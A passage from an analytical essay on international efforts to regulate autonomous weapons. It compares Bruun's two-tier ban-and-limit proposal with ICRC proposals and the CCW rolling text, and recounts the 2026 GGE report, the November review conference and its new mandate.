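
Suppose the principle is distinction, the military interest is national security, and their abstract values are equal and cancel out. If a weapon's interference with distinction scores 4 and the military importance of using it scores 2, the result is 4/2, or 2. A higher result favours protecting the principle, so this one favours restricting the weapon. A government that scores the importance at 16 gets 4/16, or 0.25, and will probably reach the opposite conclusion.

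The formula can therefore show which estimate the two sides disagree about, but it does not resolve the disagreement. Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign numbers because there is no consensus on them. They acknowledge that estimates of severity and likelihood are subjective, and that it is hard to say who belongs to the "community" whose tolerance for risk should count.

They suggest that their framework could contribute to a two-tier agreement, but its results would sometimes differ from those of an agency test. Their grid rates "minimal" harm as negligible even when it is certain to occur, so a weapon with online learning might pass if it could do very little damage. But the Stockholm experts seemed to reject such weapons whatever the context.

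A different objection is that a weapon's effects can be unlawful even if its user can anticipate them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack near Bakhmut in Ukraine about two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". A user who knows this still has to know that everyone in the area is a lawful target. The agency test can therefore only supplement the existing rules on distinction and proportionality.

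Castellanos-Jankiewicz's main criticism, as the Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] "AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules"* (2026) summarises it, is that international proposals leave an accountability gap when weapons operate without human control. The criticism is of these proposals in general, not of Bruun's report. Bruun's requirement for clear roles would help investigators find the people involved, but it would not determine which of them is liable if they all followed the rules and the weapon still killed civilians.

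### Would tier 1 forbid anything new?

If tier 1 covers only weapons that are unlawful in all circumstances, it may add little to existing law. The ICRC already thinks weapons that keep learning during an attack are probably unlawful, and most known military systems do not do this. A ban on such weapons would resemble the earlier CCW bans on weapons that armies did not want.

Such a ban could still be useful. The ICRC (2026) argues in an advocacy paper that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns and reduce their legal risks. Banning a weapon can also be easier before armies depend on it. The ICRC's position paper cites the protocol on blinding lasers and the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration on exploding bullets as successful examples.

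Tier 2 could also make up for a short list of bans, since a limit on a combination can be as strict as a prohibition, as with Protocol III's rule on air-delivered incendiary weapons. Tier 2 would have to be binding for this to work, because a few uncontroversial bans accompanied by voluntary good practice would change very little. Bruun leaves open whether it would be binding.

The ICRC wants more than that. In the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it proposes additions to the Geneva draft so that the text "does not merely restate" the law of war. Together with its position paper, this gives a more specific set of rules than Bruun's:

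| Issue | Bruun's suggestions | ICRC's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban those that users cannot reasonably anticipate, control and trace | Ban those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain |
| Attacks on people | No specific rule | Ban weapons that target people |
| Attacks on objects | Limit problematic combinations | Allow only military objectives by nature |
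| Civilians nearby | Limit problematic combinations | Allow use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects |
| Supervision | No specific rule | Require supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate, or self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary |

The ICRC would restrict targets to military objectives by nature, because other objects may be military objectives only temporarily. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. More than half of the experts ruled out armed trucks for the same reason.

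These rules would exclude five of the six Stockholm scenarios because of the target or the presence of civilians. Only the original Alpha-100, hunting tanks over empty land, would pass on both points. It would still have to meet the rule on supervision, which would be difficult because it is intended for places without a radio link. The ICRC's proposals would therefore have a much greater effect than a ban on online learning, and states that want these weapons would find them harder to accept.

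### Weapons that target people

The proposed ban on targeting people also raises the question of how much human agency can justify. A fixed gun might guard a fenced strip inside a military base, active for five minutes at a time, with an operator who watches it and can switch it off. Its users could anticipate and control its effects at least as well as those of many ordinary weapons, so it would probably pass Bruun's test. Some of her participants would still reject it, because they thought reducing a human being to data points is dehumanising and violates human dignity. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert making a similar objection, that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

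The ICRC's main legal argument fits the agency test better. People have to write a target profile in advance, but the soldiers it describes can behave in countless ways. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. If users can hardly ever anticipate the effects well enough, a general ban may be safer and simpler than judging each use separately. The experts who would permit Beta-100 under tight limits reject the premise that users can hardly ever anticipate the effects.

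The ICRC also gives two reasons that have little to do with users' control. Police and other security forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. States and armed groups might also acquire or modify them for unlawful purposes. Better control would not solve the second problem, since a group that wants to murder civilians may already have full control of its weapons.

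Human agency can therefore support much of the case for a ban, but not all of it. Other proposals add a separate prohibition to cover the rest. Human Rights Watch would ban weapons that always operate without meaningful human control, and also weapons that select human targets using data such as weight, heat or sound. *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing note by the civil society organisation Article 36, argues for a ban on targeting people but stresses that this would not be enough on its own.

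The ICRC's draft wording covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase that also appears in the rules on mines. It also covers weapons whose target profiles represent people in some other way. The wording would not cover an attack on a crewed tank, because the profile describes the vehicle. The legal argument explains this distinction, since a tank's status is much more stable than a person's. The dignity argument explains it less well, since the crew also die because a sensor reading matched a profile. A few of the Stockholm experts objected to such attacks for this reason.

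Bruun's work on earlier treaties suggests that states could adopt a separate ban on ethical grounds. Such a ban would fit awkwardly into tier 1, which she describes as covering what is unlawful in all circumstances, because some of the banned weapons would be unlawful only because of the new treaty.

Governments have not yet begun to negotiate such a treaty. On 20 November 2026, the ICRC (2026) regretted that the CCW's review conference had failed to agree on a mandate for negotiations. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, called on states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

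## The two-tier idea in the Geneva talks

### Two versions of the idea in 2023

In its May 2023 report, the GGE agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. It added that, when necessary, states should limit a weapon's targets, duration, area and scale of operation, and train its operators. This resembles a two-tier approach, with a ban followed by a list of limits and requirements, but the ban covered only what was already illegal, and each government could decide when the limits were necessary.

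States also put forward two rival texts that year. The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom submitted draft articles that would prohibit, among other things, weapons whose purpose is to attack civilians and weapons whose attacks no human command would be responsible for. The articles would subject other autonomous weapons to measures such as self-destruct mechanisms and restrictions on targets. Argentina and other states, many of them Latin American, proposed a sixth protocol to the CCW. It would ban autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control and regulate the rest so that people keep that control.

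Both texts fit the label "two-tiered", but the first group based its articles on existing IHL, while Argentina's group wanted a binding treaty because it thought the existing rules were not enough. The difference could matter for a weapon like the original Alpha-100, which hunts tanks out of radio contact. Under the draft articles, the main question would be whether a commander was responsible for a lawful attack. Under the protocol, states would also have to decide whether people have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can stop. A government could therefore endorse a two-tiered approach without giving up any weapon it may lawfully use today.

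### The Chair's rolling text

In November 2023 the CCW's members put off this dispute when they told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which could be the basis for a treaty or a non-binding document. The group's chair, In den Bosch, called this "a carefully crafted formula". In 2024 he combined the states' proposals into a "rolling text" and then revised it repeatedly. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, he counts 30 days of formal meetings over three years, besides many informal consultations.

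The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), overlaps considerably with Bruun's suggestions:

| Issue | Bruun's suggestions | December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban those that users cannot reasonably anticipate, control and trace | Ban use if the effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances |
| Learning after activation | Closest to an agreed ban | States should ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a person |
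| Limits on use | Combinations of target, place and technique | Types of target, duration, area and number of engagements |
| Knowledge | Realistic simulations, training, extensive knowledge of the environment | Realistic simulations, training, understanding of the weapon's capabilities and limitations |
| Responsibility | Clear roles from programmers to commanders | A responsible chain of command, and accountability across the weapon's life cycle |

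The draft does not refer to Bruun's report. Much of the overlap probably has a common origin, since the GGE had already listed limits on targets, duration and area in 2023.

The draft's central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", resembles Bruun's human agency. But Bruun uses agency to decide what to ban, while the draft treats judgement and control as a means of complying with existing law, and says that states "should" take measures to ensure them. For example, nearly everyone in Stockholm rejected online learning for target recognition, while the draft only advises against it, and only if it changes the mission significantly.

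The advice on stopping a weapon is similarly flexible. States should ensure that they can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Alpha-100 could meet this advice by destroying itself after two hours, although no operator could call it back before then.

Another measure would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects" within a defined perimeter. Read literally, this would exclude weapons aimed at soldiers, but it too is only a recommendation, and its stated purpose is to protect civilians. The draft has no explicit ban on targeting people, and it does not restrict machine learning in target recognition or rule out attacks near civilians. Its only mention of ethics is a recommendation that states show "due regard" for ethical considerations.

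The draft prohibits attacks on civilians, but this restates an IHL rule that does not protect civilians who are directly participating in hostilities. The prohibition therefore does not clearly exclude the weapon that every Stockholm expert found unacceptable, the version of Beta-100 that infers from posture and emotion whether a civilian is fighting.

### What survived in September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The agreed elements keep much of what Bruun would put in tier 2. They include responsible human command, suitable limits on targets, duration and area, and the ability to deactivate a weapon where feasible, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). States should also guard against biased data and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

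Tier 1 did worse than Tier 2. In a working paper for the review conference, the ICRC said the group had failed to agree on the content of prohibitions and restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of IHL. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but did not make it into the final text. The December draft had contained a version of this ban, which was the part of the draft closest to Bruun's first tier.

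According to the UN transcript, the delegate of Austria, which supports a treaty, said the result of the last week was well below its expectations because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had been removed. Austria still considered the agreed elements a solid basis for negotiations. The delegate did not name the delegations or list the paragraphs.

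The description of the weapons also changed. The December draft and the version of 5 June 2026 both required some "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other technology, while the final wording covers weapons and technological components "operating together". The chair thought the new phrase meant the same thing. Aurel Sari compares the wordings in a legal analysis for EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), and doubts that they are equivalent, because modern forces can link sensors, software and weapons in combinations that change during an operation. A sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it could feed data into an attack, and states might then have to include it in a legal review.

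The final description is also narrower because it refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The December draft explicitly covered weapons even when they were used only to injure people or damage objects. Bruun's term avoids this restriction by leaving out "lethal".

These results fit her prediction that states would agree on tier 2 more easily than on tier 1, at least while tier 2's requirements stay general.

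### What governments wanted next

The GGE's report left it to the CCW's review conference in November to decide what to do with the elements. Support for negotiations had been growing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 countries declared the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and that more than 70 did so a year later. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW members among them, just over half of the convention's 128 parties.

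Supporters of a treaty argued that the remaining disagreements were a reason to negotiate, since more discussion without a clear aim would not resolve them. Austria also wanted to prevent differing national interpretations that could weaken the law. These states thought a binding text would settle questions that existing IHL leaves to each government.

Russia saw no convincing case for extra prohibitions or restrictions. In September its delegate argued that IHL already applies fully to weapons with artificial intelligence, and that such weapons could reduce the harm of war. Russia accepted the need for human control but wanted states to decide for themselves how to exercise it, an arrangement close to the patchwork that worried Austria.

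The United States preferred a non-binding document. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the US working paper of 4 November, states could update such a document as technology and military practice changed, and apply it without waiting for ratification. The United States also thought that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Its proposal to finish a first version only by the end of 2029 weakens its argument about speed.

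Several proposals were on the table when the conference opened:

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair of the committee handling the issue | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |

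The seven countries wanted negotiators to build on the September elements (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). They did not propose specific bans. Schialer's proposal gave the negotiators an extra year (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, had already shown wide support for negotiations. On 29 October its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for a draft resolution calling on the CCW's members to proceed to negotiate an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and nine countries, including China, abstained. The 163 governments in favour did not necessarily all want a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous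 weapons* gave a lower count for that position at the conference itself, although the two bodies have different memberships.

### The review conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026). Members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, according to the conference's final document, which does not identify who objected. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty, says Russia blocked the agenda.

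Løvold (2026) also gives the most detailed account of the closed sessions, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He reports that early in the week a clear majority backed Schialer's plan for a protocol. By Thursday evening, all of its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

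On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. Over the following hours, the treaty's supporters made repeated concessions. The proposed outcome became a protocol again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption that it would be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

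At about two in the morning on Saturday, the screen showed a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The proposal now left the instrument's legal status open but still named both tiers. Løvold writes that Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared. Russia's second reported objection is striking because the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons".

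Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for the outcome, though the final objections he describes are Russian. He also repeats a rumour from the talks that the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an AFP report, says that Russian opposition weakened the outcome and that the United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. It says the talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November, although the conference's decision is dated 20 November.

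### The new mandate

The GGE now has to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. 日本時事新聞 describes the rest of the mandate from the adopted final document. The instrument is to specify the IHL principles and requirements that apply to these weapons, and ways to implement them. The group will also consider whether states need to codify and develop that law. Its report, due at the CCW members' 2028 meeting, must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

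The group will meet for ten days a year. In 2027 it will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and the chair will report on progress to the members' meeting of 10 to 12 November. The new mandate combines the 2028 deadline from Schialer's proposal with the number of meeting days from the American one.

The new mandate goes further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. The conference formally endorsed the September elements, and the group must now turn them into a document. Delegates will have to bargain over its wording whether they call this negotiation or elaboration. For supporters of a treaty, the lack of any commitment to a binding result is a more serious loss than the choice of term, and any recommendation for a binding result also requires consensus.

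The place of the two-tier structure is similarly uncertain, because the mandate neither requires nor excludes prohibitions. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), a report by the Chinese service of the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the conference's Swiss president as saying that the work will clarify which weapons IHL prohibits and which states may regulate instead. This is a two-tier approach, but its first tier could consist entirely of existing law, as in the American draft articles of 2023.

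Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Campaigners mostly viewed the result negatively. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to pursue rules elsewhere.

### Whether to leave the CCW

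One alternative is the General Assembly, which adopted resolution 79/62 in December 2024. The resolution led to consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in 2025. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind states, but a majority there can start treaty negotiations or adopt a finished treaty. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. Willing states could also organise talks independently, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

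Moving the talks out of the CCW would remove the veto, so supporters could restore the ban on unpredictable weapons, add one on targeting people and make both binding without Russian or American consent. The CCW's defenders answer that the countries that matter most would not join such a treaty. Russia calls work in other forums counterproductive, and Britain considers the CCW uniquely suited to the subject. Japan argued in 2024 that rules would be effective only if states with advanced technology took part. 日本時事新聞 supports that position on security grounds, arguing that a treaty without Japan's neighbours would restrict Japan but not their weapons.

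That concern applies to a CCW protocol too, because a protocol binds only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, compared with 128 for the convention. Consensus gives the major powers a say over the text but does not oblige them to accept it. The CCW does offer a chance that they will follow rules they helped to write, even if they stay outside the protocol.

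That chance is worth less the weaker the rules become. The September elements have the support of every CCW member but add few clear restrictions. A separate treaty could contain much stricter ones, but keeping its members might be difficult if their rivals stay out. Al-Monitor (2026) points out that European states recently withdrew from the landmine ban because of threats from Russia.
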